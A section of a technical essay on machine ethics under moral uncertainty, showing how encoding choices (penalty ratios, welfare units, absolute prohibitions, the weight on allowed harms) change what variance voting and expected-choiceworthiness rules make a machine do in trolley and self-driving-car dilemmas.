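The double grid, which has a compromise option, shows the effect of ratios. Let the deontological scores for pushing, switching and doing nothing be (−p, −1, 0), so pushing is p times as bad as switching. The utilitarian scores remain (−1, −2, −X). Assume equal credences, p greater than 1 and X greater than 2.

Lockhart's method puts each theory's worst option at 0 and its best at 1, so switching gets (X − 2)/(X − 1) from utilitarianism and (p − 1)/p from deontology. Pushing gets 1 from utilitarianism and 0 from deontology, and doing nothing gets the reverse, so each has a total of 1. Switching wins if its own total is greater than 1:

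(X − 2)/(X − 1) + (p − 1)/p > 1

which simplifies to

p > (X − 1)/(X − 2)

Switching, the compromise, wins only if p is greater than 2 with three people on the main track, or greater than 4/3 with five. The threshold is lower with five because switching is then three quarters of the way from the worst option to the best on the utilitarian scale, compared with halfway with three. The higher switching scores on that scale, the smaller its deontological advantage over pushing has to be for it to win.

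Variance voting has the same threshold. If a theory puts its middle option a fraction m of the way from worst to best, the standard deviation of its scores is √(2(1 − m + m²))/3 of the range. This is the same for m and 1 − m. Exactly at the threshold, the two theories' fractions add up to 1, so they have equal standard deviations and all three options tie. Above it, switching wins. (Below it, Lockhart's method ties pushing with doing nothing, while variance voting picks the favourite of whichever theory puts switching closer to its halfway point. That is how lowering p to 1.1 made the machine push in the earlier demonstration of three verdicts.)

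Ecoffet and Lehman set p to 4 and found that variance voting readily chose the compromise when credences were similar. By the calculation above, with p = 4 and equal credences, the compromise wins whenever X is greater than 7/3. With p = 1.1, X would have to be greater than 12, and their experiments only went up to X = 10. Their algorithm uses the broad version, so its exact boundary would be different, but their finding still depends on the penalty they chose.

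MEC has a simpler condition for switching. At equal credences, it ranks switching highest if p is greater than 2 and X is greater than 3. If p is 1.5 and X is 5, variance voting ranks switching highest, but MEC ranks pushing highest.

Very large penalties have a stranger effect, shown in the next table. With five people on the main track, the machine switches when its credence in utilitarianism is within the range given. It does nothing at lower credences and pushes at higher ones.

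| Penalty for pushing (p) | Variance voting switches | MEC switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 41% to 68% | 25% to 50% |
| 4 | 25% to 75% | 25% to 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% to 78% | 25% to 99.9% |

Under MEC, a higher penalty for pushing makes the machine less willing to push and has no effect on the choice between switching and doing nothing. Under variance voting, it hardly protects the large man at all once p is above 4. Even if p grows without limit, the machine still pushes when the credence in utilitarianism is above about 78%. Meanwhile, the machine becomes far more willing to switch. At p = 1,000, almost all of deontology's fixed spread separates pushing from the other two options, which leaves deontology nearly indifferent between switching and doing nothing. A credence of 0.1% in utilitarianism is then enough to make the machine divert the trolley towards two people. A designer who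 raised the penalty to be strict about pushing would probably not expect this. (The large penalties in the doomsday grid distort the vote in a similar way.)

### Reading the ratio off attitudes to risk

A designer can also find p by comparing gambles, which earlier served to tell two deontological encodings apart. If a deontologist considers a gamble that leads to pushing with probability q, and to doing nothing otherwise, exactly as bad as switching for certain, then

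q × (−p) = −1, so p = 1/q

Indifference at 25% gives Ecoffet and Lehman's p of 4, and indifference at 50% gives p = 2.

For some decisions, a rough answer is enough. At equal credences, the compromise wins if q is less than (X − 2)/(X − 1), which is 75% when X is 5. The designer only has to ask whether the deontologist would rather switch for certain than take a 75% chance of pushing. If so, p is greater than 4/3 and the machine switches, whatever p's exact value. Anyone who thinks pushing is much worse than switching will presumably answer yes. In this dilemma, then, attitudes to risk rule out a penalty such as 1.1 for most deontologists, though they don't determine the exact penalty.

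A theory's ranking of gambles may reflect caution as well as moral seriousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an outcome that is twice as choiceworthy need not have twice the utility in expected utility theory. A deontologist might think that pushing is only twice as bad as switching, but be so averse to risking grave wrongs that they are indifferent at 25%. Then p is 4 if scores represent the theory's ranking of gambles, but 2 if they measure the strength of moral reasons. With three people on the main track, the compromise wins if p is 4 and only ties if p is 2.

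The designer must also treat both theories alike. The head count represents the preferences of a risk-neutral utilitarian. A more cautious utilitarian might score harm to n people as −n², which gives (−1, −4, −25) when X is 5. The compromise then needs a p of only 8/7.

It is also unclear whether deontologists should evaluate a gamble by averaging its outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that recklessly endangering someone is wrong even if, by luck, no harm follows. On this view, the gamble's harmless outcome is worse than doing nothing, because the agent has still gambled with a man's life. Suppose the recklessness scores −0.5 when no push results. Indifference at a 25% chance of a push then means that 0.25p + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1, so the penalty p is 2.5 instead of 4. To find p, the designer would first need a score for recklessness, and a deontologist who holds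 this view may deny that recklessness has a score independent of the gamble's odds.

### Absolute prohibitions

Some theories forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. Suppose one such theory forbids pushing and any gamble that might lead to it, but treats switching as bad but not forbidden. Then switching for certain is better than any such gamble, however small the chance q of pushing. No q above zero makes the two equally bad, so p = 1/q has no finite value. Such preferences violate the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that an impermissible option remain impermissible if the probabilities change very slightly. The theory's mathematics therefore can't be used to derive the scores.

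One possible fix is an infinite penalty. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, discusses a model by Colyvan, Cox and Steele that scores absolutely prohibited acts at −∞ and absolutely obligatory acts at +∞. An option with a tiny chance of breaking a prohibition then has an expected score of −∞, the same as an option that is certain to break it. An option with some chance of fulfilling an obligation and some chance of violating one has no defined expected score. Tarsney calls the danger "Pascalian paralysis". Variance voting can't solve this problem, because a row of scores that contains −∞ has no finite mean or standard deviation.

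Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that absolutists have no good way to handle risk. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out the available answers. If a theory forbids every act with any chance of breaking a moral rule, it forbids almost everything, since almost any act might break a forgotten promise. The theory could forbid only acts certain to break the rule, but there are almost no such acts, or it could forbid acts whose chance of breaking the rule is above some threshold t.

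Smith and Jackson's case of two skiers shows a problem with thresholds. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the agent can stop each one only by shooting. The agent's theory requires killing deliberate attackers and absolutely forbids killing people who endanger others unknowingly. Suppose the threshold t is 10% and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. Each shot is then permitted on its own, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so the agent may not shoot both. Adopting a threshold also replaces one number that is hard to justify with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why the acceptable risk of killing an innocent person should be 0.1% rather than 0.2% or 0.01%.

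Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the threshold should apply separately to each person whose rights are at risk. Neither skier faces more than an 8% chance of being wrongly killed, so the agent may shoot both. Huemer objects with a case in which a soldier can end a just war in either of two ways. He can shoot one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, which kills a million innocent people. With a threshold of 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. This case seems decisive against a per-person threshold as the only limit on risk.

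Tarsney's own defence of thresholds does not depend on the size of the penalty. It uses stochastic dominance: one option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some level. In his example, a man has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Breaking a promise scores −∞ and keeping one scores +∞. If he made no promise, painting scores +5 and the game scores +20. Suppose the chance that he promised is one half. Painting is certain to score at least +5, while the game has only a 50% chance of doing so. The two are equally likely to reach +20, and only painting can reach +∞. So painting dominates, as it does whenever the chance that he promised is at least one half. Replacing the infinities with −9,001 and +9,001 gives the same answer.

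This removes the designer's discretion over the size of the penalty, but the answer still depends on the encoding. For painting to dominate when the promise is uncertain, keeping a promise must score higher than going to the game. If keeping a promise only avoids the penalty, painting scores +5 either way and only going to the game can score +20, so painting never dominates unless the promise is certain. The rule is also weak. It treats white lies and killings alike, and it would not stop a judge from punishing a defendant with a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney presents it as a minimum requirement to which deontologists can add stricter ones.

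Huemer recommends giving up absolute prohibitions. If a violation that is certain to occur counts against an act with finite weight W, then a violation with probability q counts with weight qW, and W can be measured by how much ordinary good it takes to outweigh the violation. Tarsney thinks that this gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology, but his own argument against absolutism shows how hard it is to avoid. The argument starts from the claim that an agent may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, and concludes, through a series of small steps, that an agent may kill ten innocent people to save 10,000. On Huemer's view, the two claims are equivalent. If W is measured in lives, the first requires that 0.01W be less than 10 and the second that 10W be less than 10,000, and both mean that W is less than 1,000.

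It is possible to represent an absolute prohibition with finite scores if the value of everything else has a limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an approach, due to Lazar and Lee-Stronach and to Black, in which each additional life saved adds less than the one before. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total and killing an innocent person scores −1,000, then no number of lives justifies a certain killing, but a large enough number justifies a risk of up to 10%. Attitudes to risk can then fix the penalty after all. A theorist who would accept at most a 1% risk, whatever the benefit, needs a penalty of 10,000. (The designer still has to decide how quickly the value of extra lives declines.)

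The prohibition may not remain absolute once the designer combines the theory with others. Suppose this theory and an ordinary utilitarianism each have a credence of 0.5 and share a unit, and utilitarianism counts every life as 1 without limit. Under MEC, the machine then kills one person whenever doing so saves more than about 900 others. The designer could prevent this by using *lexicographic* scores, which rank options by their chance of violating the prohibition and use everything else only to break ties. But then even a tiny credence in the prohibition would force the machine to minimize the chance of a violation, whatever the consequences.

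## What unit welfare is counted in

Ecoffet and Lehman's utilitarian calculation counts the people the trolley harms without specifying how badly, so a broken leg counts as much as a death. A designer told to "minimize harm" could instead count deaths, years of life lost, injuries weighted by severity, or felt wellbeing. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on value alignment, defines an ethical theory as a function that assigns a real number to every action, which leaves open what the number measures.

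Suppose that in the double grid the trolley slows down on the side track and only breaks two people's legs. Switching then scores −2 if the designer counts people harmed and 0 if the designer counts deaths. If the designer counts deaths, switching is the best option for utilitarianism and no longer a compromise. The calculations below assume that the trolley kills everyone it hits.

### Changing only the unit

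If everyone in the double grid has 15 years left to live, counting years instead of deaths multiplies every utilitarian score by 15. A designer could also use a unit like the "young life saved-equivalent", which MacAskill and colleagues mention in a footnote. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, measures results in this unit, and one unit is as good as saving one young child according to the values of GiveWell's median staff member. If a young life counts as 60 years, each death in the grid counts as a quarter of a unit.

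The table shows the choices with five people on the main track, equal credences, and Ecoffet and Lehman's deontological scores of −4 for pushing, −1 for switching and 0 for doing nothing.

| Utilitarian unit | Push | Switch | Nothing | MEC chooses | Variance voting chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | −1 | −2 | −5 | Switch | Switch |
| Years of life | −15 | −30 | −75 | Push | Switch |
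| Young lives | −0.25 | −0.5 | −1.25 | Nothing | Switch |

In this case, MEC selects switching only if the designer multiplies the death count by a number between 1/3 and 3. Changing the unit from utils to micro-utils multiplies the count by a million, so MEC would select pushing instead. The result of variance voting doesn't depend on the unit, and it selects switching in every row.

### Curving the scale

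A designer might think that each additional death matters less than the one before, and so score an option by the negative logarithm of the number of deaths. With base 2, the utilitarian scores for 1, 2 and 5 deaths change from (−1, −2, −5) to (0, −1, −2.32), and the ranking stays the same.

The next table uses variance voting with equal credences and a milder deontological penalty for pushing, 1.5 instead of 4.

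| Encoding | Push | Switch | Nothing | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deontology (−1.5, −1, 0) | −1.07 | −0.27 | 1.34 | |
| Utilitarianism, deaths | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.37 | |
| *Weighted sum* | −0.04 | 0.06 | −0.02 | **Switch** |
| Utilitarianism, logarithm of deaths | 1.16 | 0.11 | −1.28 | |
| *Weighted sum with the same deontology* | 0.05 | −0.08 | 0.03 | **Push** |

With the logarithm, the machine pushes, which is the worst option according to deontology. This is surprising because the logarithm makes five deaths less bad relative to one, which one might expect to give deontology more influence and lead the machine to do nothing.

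This happens because switching loses most of its support from utilitarianism. The step from one death to two is a quarter of the distance from one death to five on the straight scale, but 43% of it on the logarithmic scale. Variance voting stretches both sets of scores to the same spread, so the lower stakes overall don't weaken utilitarianism's vote. But the gap between pushing and switching grows from 0.59 to 1.05, and switching now gets only 0.11 from utilitarianism, too little to make up for the −0.27 it gets from deontology.

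The gap between one death and two is 1 on both scales, and under MEC the curve reduces pushing's lead over doing nothing from 1.25 to 0.41, as expected. Pushing wins on both scales, but MEC's result also depends on the base of the logarithm. In base 10, the utilitarian scores are (0, −0.30, −0.70), and doing nothing wins. The base makes no difference to variance voting, because changing it only changes the unit.

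The logarithm can't give a finite score to an option that kills nobody. Taking the logarithm of one plus the number of deaths avoids this, and variance voting still selects pushing. Even a square root is enough for pushing to win, though only narrowly. This result depends on the deontological penalty being mild. With five people on the main track, the logarithm raises the penalty needed for the compromise to win from 1.33 to about 1.76, so Ecoffet and Lehman's penalty of 4 leads to switching on either scale. At a penalty of 1.5, the machine switches when more than four people are on the main track if the designer counts deaths, or more than eight if the designer uses the logarithm.

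### Counting a different quantity

The previous two changes kept the utilitarian ranking, but counting years of life lost instead of deaths can change it when people have different numbers of years left. Suppose the large man would lose 60 years and everyone else would lose 10. The utilitarian scores are then −60 for pushing, −20 for switching and −50 for doing nothing. Pushing goes from the best option under utilitarianism to the worst, which it already was under deontology.

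No rule that respects unanimity can now choose to push, whatever the credences are. With the penalty for pushing still at 1.5, the machine using variance voting flips the switch if the credence in utilitarianism is above about 48%, and otherwise does nothing. When the designer counted deaths, it pushed at any credence above about 58%. At equal credences it flips the switch under either way of counting, so a designer who tested only that case wouldn't notice the difference.

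Pushing can be ruled out in this way even if it isn't the worst option under utilitarianism. If the large man has more than twice as many years left as each of the others, switching is better than pushing under both theories.

### Whether utilitarianism fixes its own ratios

A utilitarian could object that the logarithm doesn't represent utilitarianism. Unlike many deontologists, a utilitarian who maximizes expected wellbeing must have a settled ranking of gambles, which fixes the ratios between differences in value. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a utilitarian who considers saving person A for certain as good as a 50% chance of saving both B and C. For this person, the step from saving nobody to saving one is as large as the step from saving one to saving two.

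The same test distinguishes the two scales in the double grid. One option kills two people for certain, and the other is a gamble that kills five people with probability q and one person otherwise. On the straight scale, the options are equally bad when q is 25%, because each then has an expected toll of two deaths. On the logarithmic scale, they are equally bad when q is 1/2.32, or 43%. The gamble then has an expected toll of 2.7 deaths, so anyone who wants to minimize expected deaths has to reject the logarithmic scale.

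But the designer can get almost the same scores without the logarithm. Suppose the large man and the two people on the side track would lose 30 years each, and the five people on the main track would lose 20 each. The total loss is then 30 years for pushing, 60 for switching and 100 for doing nothing, so the step from pushing to switching is 43% of the whole range, as it was with the logarithm. Variance voting again favors pushing at equal credences with a penalty of 1.5. Adding up years is as utilitarian as adding up deaths, so the ratios depend on which one the designer chooses.

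Choosing wellbeing as the quantity doesn't settle the unit either. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves tentatively concludes that the word "well-being", at least before the 1940s, did not refer to a single quantity. Several measures could rank lives in the same order of how good they are for a person but differ on how much better one is than another. She compares this to the size of cubic packages. People can agree on which of two is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, face area or volume.

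Expected utility theory offers one way to choose a measure. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that rankings of gambles by how good they are for each person, and by how good they are overall, satisfy the theory's axioms. He also assumed that a gamble is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. It follows that overall good can be written as a sum of individual utilities, each derived from the ranking of gambles for one person. Harsanyi took this as a defence of utilitarianism. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that he had given no reason to think these utilities measure wellbeing, since any increasing transformation of them ranks outcomes that involve no risk the same way.

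Greaves defends Harsanyi by comparing "well-being" to "mass". In Newtonian physics, "mass" could mean either of two quantities that relativity later distinguished, and textbook writers were free to stipulate which one they meant. Harsanyi could likewise stipulate what he meant by "well-being". In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory, but he still finds a defence of Harsanyi based on that feature inadequate on normative grounds. A designer can see the problem without knowing who is right, because both sides accept that a ranking of risk-free outcomes doesn't supply the ratios, and they disagree about what does.

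To see how this could affect the machine, suppose the large man is 30, the other people are 54, and everyone would otherwise live to 80. Suppose also that living 25 years is just as good for a person as an even chance of living 100 years or dying at birth. The square root of years lived represents that judgment, because √25 is half of √100.

| Measure of loss | Push | Switch | Nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
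| Years | −50 | −52 | −130 |
| Square root of years lived | −3.47 | −3.19 | −7.98 |

The first row favours pushing and the second favours switching. The designer applies the square root to each person before adding up the losses, so it can change the ranking, unlike the logarithm of total deaths. The second row is prioritarian if wellbeing is measured in years lived, but utilitarian if it is measured as the utility derived from gambles. With the mild deontology used above, variance voting selects switching on both rows at equal credences, but if the credence in utilitarianism is above about 94%, it selects pushing on the first row and switching on the second.

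The designer also has to compare one person's wellbeing with another's. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi's theorem allows each person's scale its own multiplier and therefore supports at most a weighted sum. A designer who counts heads assumes all the multipliers are equal. If the large man's multiplier were more than twice everyone else's, utilitarianism would rank switching above pushing, even though pushing kills fewer people. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that the difficulty of such comparisons has encouraged researchers to develop methods that learn from people's preferences.

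Some levels of welfare may not be comparable. According to *utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, a forum post about a paper on the subject, many people think welfare consists of different goods that are hard to compare, and society is far from agreeing fully on which individuals are better off. The post defends utilitarianism against this criticism, but a designer who needs one number for each option would still have to fill in the missing comparisons.

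The objection is therefore right about a utilitarian theory that includes a measure of wellbeing. It gives a designer good reason to reject a logarithm of deaths, but none to prefer deaths to years, or years to their square root.

### Theories that share a currency

A designer who can't decide between two measures of welfare could divide utilitarianism's credence between them. This is easiest if the two versions share a unit. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney argues that some classes of moral theories share enough principles to allow precise quantitative comparisons. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of two forms of utilitarianism that treat human welfare the same way, but only one gives weight to animals. Saving a human life presumably matters equally on both.

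Variance voting would lose this information if it normalized the two theories separately. When an option affects many animals, the theory that counts them has a wider spread of scores, so normalization shrinks its vote on human lives. To avoid this, MacAskill and colleagues normalize comparable theories together on their common scale. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using MEC to merge comparable theories into one "virtual" theory before any voting.

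Deaths and years of life are harder to merge, because the designer needs an exchange rate between them. In the earlier case, the large man would lose 60 years and everyone else 10. A death is therefore worth 10 years if the designer sets the rate by one of the people on the tracks, and 60 if the designer sets it by the large man. If utilitarianism's credence is divided equally between the two counts, its merged scores are as follows.

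| Years per death | Push | Switch | Nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −3.5 | −2 | −5 |
| 60 | −1 | −1.17 | −2.92 |

The merged theory favours pushing if a death is worth more than 40 years and switching if it is worth less. When total credence in utilitarianism is 90% and the deontological penalty is 1.5, variance voting favours switching at the first exchange rate and pushing at the second.

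## Which harms are charged to the agent

Ecoffet and Lehman's deontology counts harm to the bystander the machine hits by switching, but not harm to the people it could have saved. Changing which harms count against the agent can reverse a theory's ranking of the options, and normalization can't undo this because it never changes that theory's ranking.

### A weight on allowed harms

Suppose deontology charges the machine 1 for switching and w for each person it allows to come to harm. Ecoffet and Lehman's encoding has w = 0. If w is 1, each allowed harm counts as much as the harm from switching. With five people on the main track, the scores in the classic grid are:

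| | Switch | Do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 |
| Deontology | −1 | −5w |

The theories disagree when w is less than 0.2, because 5w is then less than 1 and deontology prefers doing nothing. Above 0.2, both theories prefer switching, so any rule that respects unanimity makes the machine switch, whatever its credence in each theory. With X people on the main track, the threshold is 1/X.

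The next table gives the credence in utilitarianism above which the machine switches.

| w | Deontology's score for doing nothing | MEC | Variance voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.19 | −0.95 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.21 | −1.05 | Always switches | Always switches |
| 1 | −5 | Always switches | Always switches |

Under MEC, the required credence falls gradually to zero as w approaches 0.2, while under variance voting it stays at one half and then drops all at once. If deontology has 99% of the credence under variance voting, raising w from 0.19 to 0.21 changes the machine's choice from doing nothing to switching. Normalization magnifies the effect of this small change in the encoding. Deontology's two scores differ by only 0.05 both before and after the change, but with two options, normalization turns any difference into votes of +1 and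 −1.

(The broad version is less abrupt. If each episode is a single choice and X is spread evenly between 1 and 10, the required credence with five people on the track is 0.57 at w = 0, 0.56 at w = 0.1 and 0.12 at w = 0.19. It still reaches zero at w = 0.2.)

If switching harms one person and the weight is w, the machine has to save 1/w people before switching is permissible under deontology. A threshold deontologist who would kill one person only to save at least 1,000 has a w of 0.001. A designer could therefore ask deontologists how many people would be enough, although some will answer that no number is.

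In the double grid, raising w from 0 to 0.5 changes deontology's scores for pushing, switching and doing nothing from (−4, −1, 0) to (−4, −1, −2.5). Deontology now ranks switching highest, and both theories rank it above doing nothing. Under variance voting, the machine therefore always switches or pushes, whereas with w = 0 it did nothing whenever the credence in utilitarianism was below 25%. It now pushes the large man only when that credence is above about 81%, up from 75%. This threshold rises even though pushing him would save the five, because deontology's scores now run from pushing at the bottom to switching at the top, so more of its fixed spread lies between those two options.

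(The threshold for preferring switching is again 0.2, but only because switching scores −1 even though it hits two people. If deontology counted both of them, switching would score −2 and the threshold would be 0.4.)

### Where philosophers would put the weight

Philosophers disagree about whether the weight w should be at least 0.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Judith Jarvis Thomson's version of the trolley problem, in which a bystander can turn the trolley away from five people and towards one person. Most philosophers who discussed the case thought the bystander may turn it, which requires a w of at least 0.2 if each killing counts as 1. Thomson came to think in 2008 that turning it is wrong, which requires a w below 0.2.

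Other cases suggest other values of w. James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought that Jones behaves just as badly as Smith and that letting die is in itself no better than killing, so w would be 1. Frances Kamm replied to a similar argument by Derek Parfit with a case in which there are five people on each track. The bystander clearly must not turn the trolley, but if w were 1, both options would score −5 and this prohibition would make no sense.

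A single weight may not be enough to represent even one philosopher's opinions. Philippa Foot thought it would be wrong for a judge to frame and kill an innocent man, even if rioters would otherwise kill five people. If each killing carries a penalty of 1, w must be below 0.2 to fit her opinion but at least 0.2 to fit the common opinion about Thomson's bystander. A designer can fit both by adding a penalty for framing the man, much as Ecoffet and Lehman penalize pushing more than switching. But Shelly Kagan questions the assumption that the moral status of an act is a sum of separate contributions, and Kamm argues that the same feature can matter differently in different contexts. If they are right, w varies from case to case and the designer has more numbers to choose.

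Most people also think the bystander may turn the trolley but doesn't have to. A designer who encodes this as a tie has to set w to exactly 0.2 when there are five people on the track. The same weight then counts against turning the trolley to save four people and in favour of turning it to save six.

A designer could also choose a narrower scope than Ecoffet and Lehman's, for example by simplifying the doctrine of double effect into a theory that counts only harms used as a means. In the classic grid, this theory would count no harm in either option, because the death of the person on the side track is not a means of saving the five. The trolley would miss them even if the side track were empty. Deontology would therefore rank the two options equally, and the machine would switch at any credence in utilitarianism above zero. Widening the scope by setting w above 0.2 has the same result.

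### Three published deontologies

Szabo and colleagues describe a firefighting robot whose deontology has almost the opposite scope to Ecoffet and Lehman's. The robot has an absolute obligation, other things being equal, to save anyone in immediate danger of dying. It didn't start the fire, so every harm that counts against it is one it would allow. Under Ecoffet and Lehman's scope, both rooms would get a deontological score of 0, so the robot would go left at any credence in utilitarianism above zero. The large deontological penalties, and the problem they cause for MEC, exist only because this deontology counts failures to rescue against the robot.

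In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) give a self-driving car a "Kantian" theory with a different scope. Their system takes over when braking can't prevent a collision and chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. They wrote 200 scenarios, labelled each with the correct action under two theories, and used 160 for training and 40 for testing.

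| Label | Maintain course | Swerve left | Swerve right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Kantian | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The utilitarian label is the action that harms the fewest pedestrians, while the Kantian label is the same in every scenario. These definitions make the labels conflict in 140 scenarios, or 70%. Mbrice and colleagues train the car on each theory separately and never combine them. If a designer combined the labels by following the theory with more credence, the car would swerve in 140 scenarios at 51% credence in utilitarianism and in none at 49%.

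Their paper contains a second encoding of the Kantian theory, a penalty that is off by default. Swerving into anyone scores −100, however many people the car hits, and everything else scores 0, including driving straight into a crowd. If five people are ahead and the road to the left is empty, the label is "maintain course", but under the penalty both maintaining course and swerving left score 0, so even a slight credence in utilitarianism would be enough to make the car swerve. Mbrice and colleagues don't report how many of the 140 conflicts include a harmless swerve, so it isn't clear how many would remain under the penalty.

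The table below applies each encoding to two cases with five people in the vehicle's path. Turning away hits one other person in one case and nobody in the other.

| Encoding | Turning hits one person | Turning hits nobody |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ecoffet and Lehman's deontology | Continue | Indifferent |
| Mbrice and colleagues' penalty | Continue | Indifferent |
| Mbrice and colleagues' label | Continue | Continue |
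| Szabo and colleagues' duty to rescue | Not settled | Turn |

(The duty to rescue doesn't settle the case with one victim because Szabo and colleagues don't discuss harming one person in order to save another.)

The harmless turn is the best evidence against a w of exactly 0. Few deontologists would be indifferent between saving five people without harming anyone and letting them die, and any w above 0 makes the turn rank higher under deontology. Ecoffet and Lehman's choice of 0 matters little in their own grids, where every way of saving the five harms someone else, but it would be a poor choice for a machine that sometimes has a harmless way to help.

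Mbrice and colleagues justify the Kantian penalty by saying that a car which swerves into a pedestrian to spare others uses that pedestrian as a means. This is doubtful, because the swerve would save the others just as well if the pedestrian weren't there. The harm is therefore a side effect, and a theory that penalized only using people as a means would assign it no penalty. *Maintain course* also isn't the only Kantian answer to such dilemmas. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) treats the trolley problem as a conflict of obligations and approaches it through Kant's duties of justice, which concern whether an action is compatible with everyone else's freedom.

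The score of 0 for maintaining course assumes that driving straight into people only allows them to be harmed, but accounts of the distinction between doing and allowing harm disagree about this. Alan Donagan asks what would have happened if the agent had been unable to act. The car would have gone straight on, so by his test it allows the harm. Jonathan Bennett considers an agent's role positive, which roughly means that the agent does harm, if most of the ways it could have behaved would not have led to the harm. If both swerves are safe, two of the car's three actions would have avoided the harm, so maintaining course counts as doing it. Bennett's account gives little reason to think the difference matters morally, however. Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), argues that a driver who fails to swerve when their car skids towards a pedestrian does harm, even if the driver was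 only distracted or too scared to move.

Training data can also introduce a causal scope that no one chose. In the main experiment, Mbrice and colleagues trained the utilitarian car partly on the judgments of two people, who picked the more ethical outcome from each pair they were shown. The car chose the utilitarian action in only 42.5% of test scenarios. Without this feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The researchers attribute the drop to the raters' preference for self-sacrifice and for inaction over redirecting harm. A preference for inaction would amount to a low w.

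The evidence for this explanation is weak. A dislike of redirecting harm should discourage swerving in either direction, but the car trained on human feedback never swerved left and still swerved right. Mbrice and colleagues say that the model of the raters' preferences overfitted to noise. A car that always swerved left would have matched the utilitarian label in half of the 200 scenarios. The study also kept no statistics on how well the people applying the labelling rules agreed. A car can get every Kantian answer right by ignoring its surroundings, so Mbrice and colleagues use the Kantian result to check that the training works. It is not evidence that a machine can learn Kantian ethics, and they don't claim that it is.

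### Whether a new scope makes a new theory

One could object that causal scope has nothing to do with encoding, because two sets of scores that rank the options differently represent different theories. On this view, a designer who can't decide between w = 0 and w = 0.5 is uncertain about morality and should give each theory its own credence.

This is correct for theories that specify the weight. Whether saving five lives justifies killing one person is a moral question, which no choice of notation can settle. But a designer's credences may be in theories that don't specify the weight. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest taking credences from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of stakeholders. Suppose a survey gives deontology 90% and utilitarianism 10%, but doesn't ask about w. With five people on the main track, variance voting makes the machine do nothing if the designer sets w to 0.1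 and switch if the designer sets it to 0.3, and the survey contains no information about which value is right.

Dividing deontology into several theories also requires a rule that doesn't give it more influence for being divided. Ecoffet and Lehman give an example in which theories buy votes, a vote of size v costs v², and each theory's budget equals its credence. Deontology, with 40% credence, can buy a vote of √0.4, or 0.63, for doing nothing. Utilitarianism, with 60%, can buy a vote of √0.6, or 0.77, for switching, so the machine switches. If the designer splits deontology into two versions with 20% each, and both still prefer doing nothing, their votes add up to 2√0.2, or 0.89, and the machine does nothing. Nash voting avoids this because every theory gets the same budget. MEC and variance voting also avoid it, because two identical rows of scores, each with half the credence, have the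 same total influence as one row with all of it.

The objection also assumes that a complete moral theory for people would determine which harms to charge to a machine, which Woollard doubts. She defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm on the grounds that people's bodies belong to them. A person's body belongs to them only if others are generally forbidden to harm it and the person is generally free not to use it to prevent harm to others. A pedestrian has the same claim to protection whether or not the car has a human driver. But an empty driverless car doesn't own its body in the way a person does, so the usual reason for permitting an agent to allow harm is much weaker.

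Woollard discusses Geoff Keeling's case of a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car can brake, in which case the crowd dies, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which kills him and saves the crowd. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard agrees about a human driver but not about an empty car. She thinks a society could require empty cars to minimize traffic deaths as a condition of using the road, if people generally agreed that intervening was permissible and if intervening created no legal liability or serious technical problems. She leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist is in fact permissible. Her theory could therefore support a higher w for an empty car than for a human driver.

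Whether a car counts as doing harm may depend on conventions that people haven't yet agreed on. Woollard describes a paper by Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, who think autonomous machines aren't agents and are closer to natural disasters, so only the goodness of their effects matters. This suggests a w of 1, although they don't conclude that people should always build machines to maximize good outcomes. Christian List thinks machines could be moral agents, in which case the ban on doing harm would apply to them more directly.

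Woollard rules out some answers. In one case, a driverless car is taking a passenger to hospital when it comes to a pedestrian trapped on the narrow road ahead. The passenger will die if the car stops, and the pedestrian will die if it doesn't. She calls any ethics that lets the car drive on "utterly implausible", and thinks the simplest explanation is that driving on would be doing harm. Mbrice and colleagues' system doesn't cover this case, because the car could brake in time, but the case still counts against their assumption that a car does no wrong by keeping to its course. It doesn't determine how much harm should be charged to an empty car for the people it fails to save.

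## How later harms and repeated violations are counted

The calculations so far treat every harm as immediate. A machine that acts many times also needs a way to weigh later harms against immediate ones and a way to count repeated violations of the same rule. The designer chooses both methods when encoding a theory.

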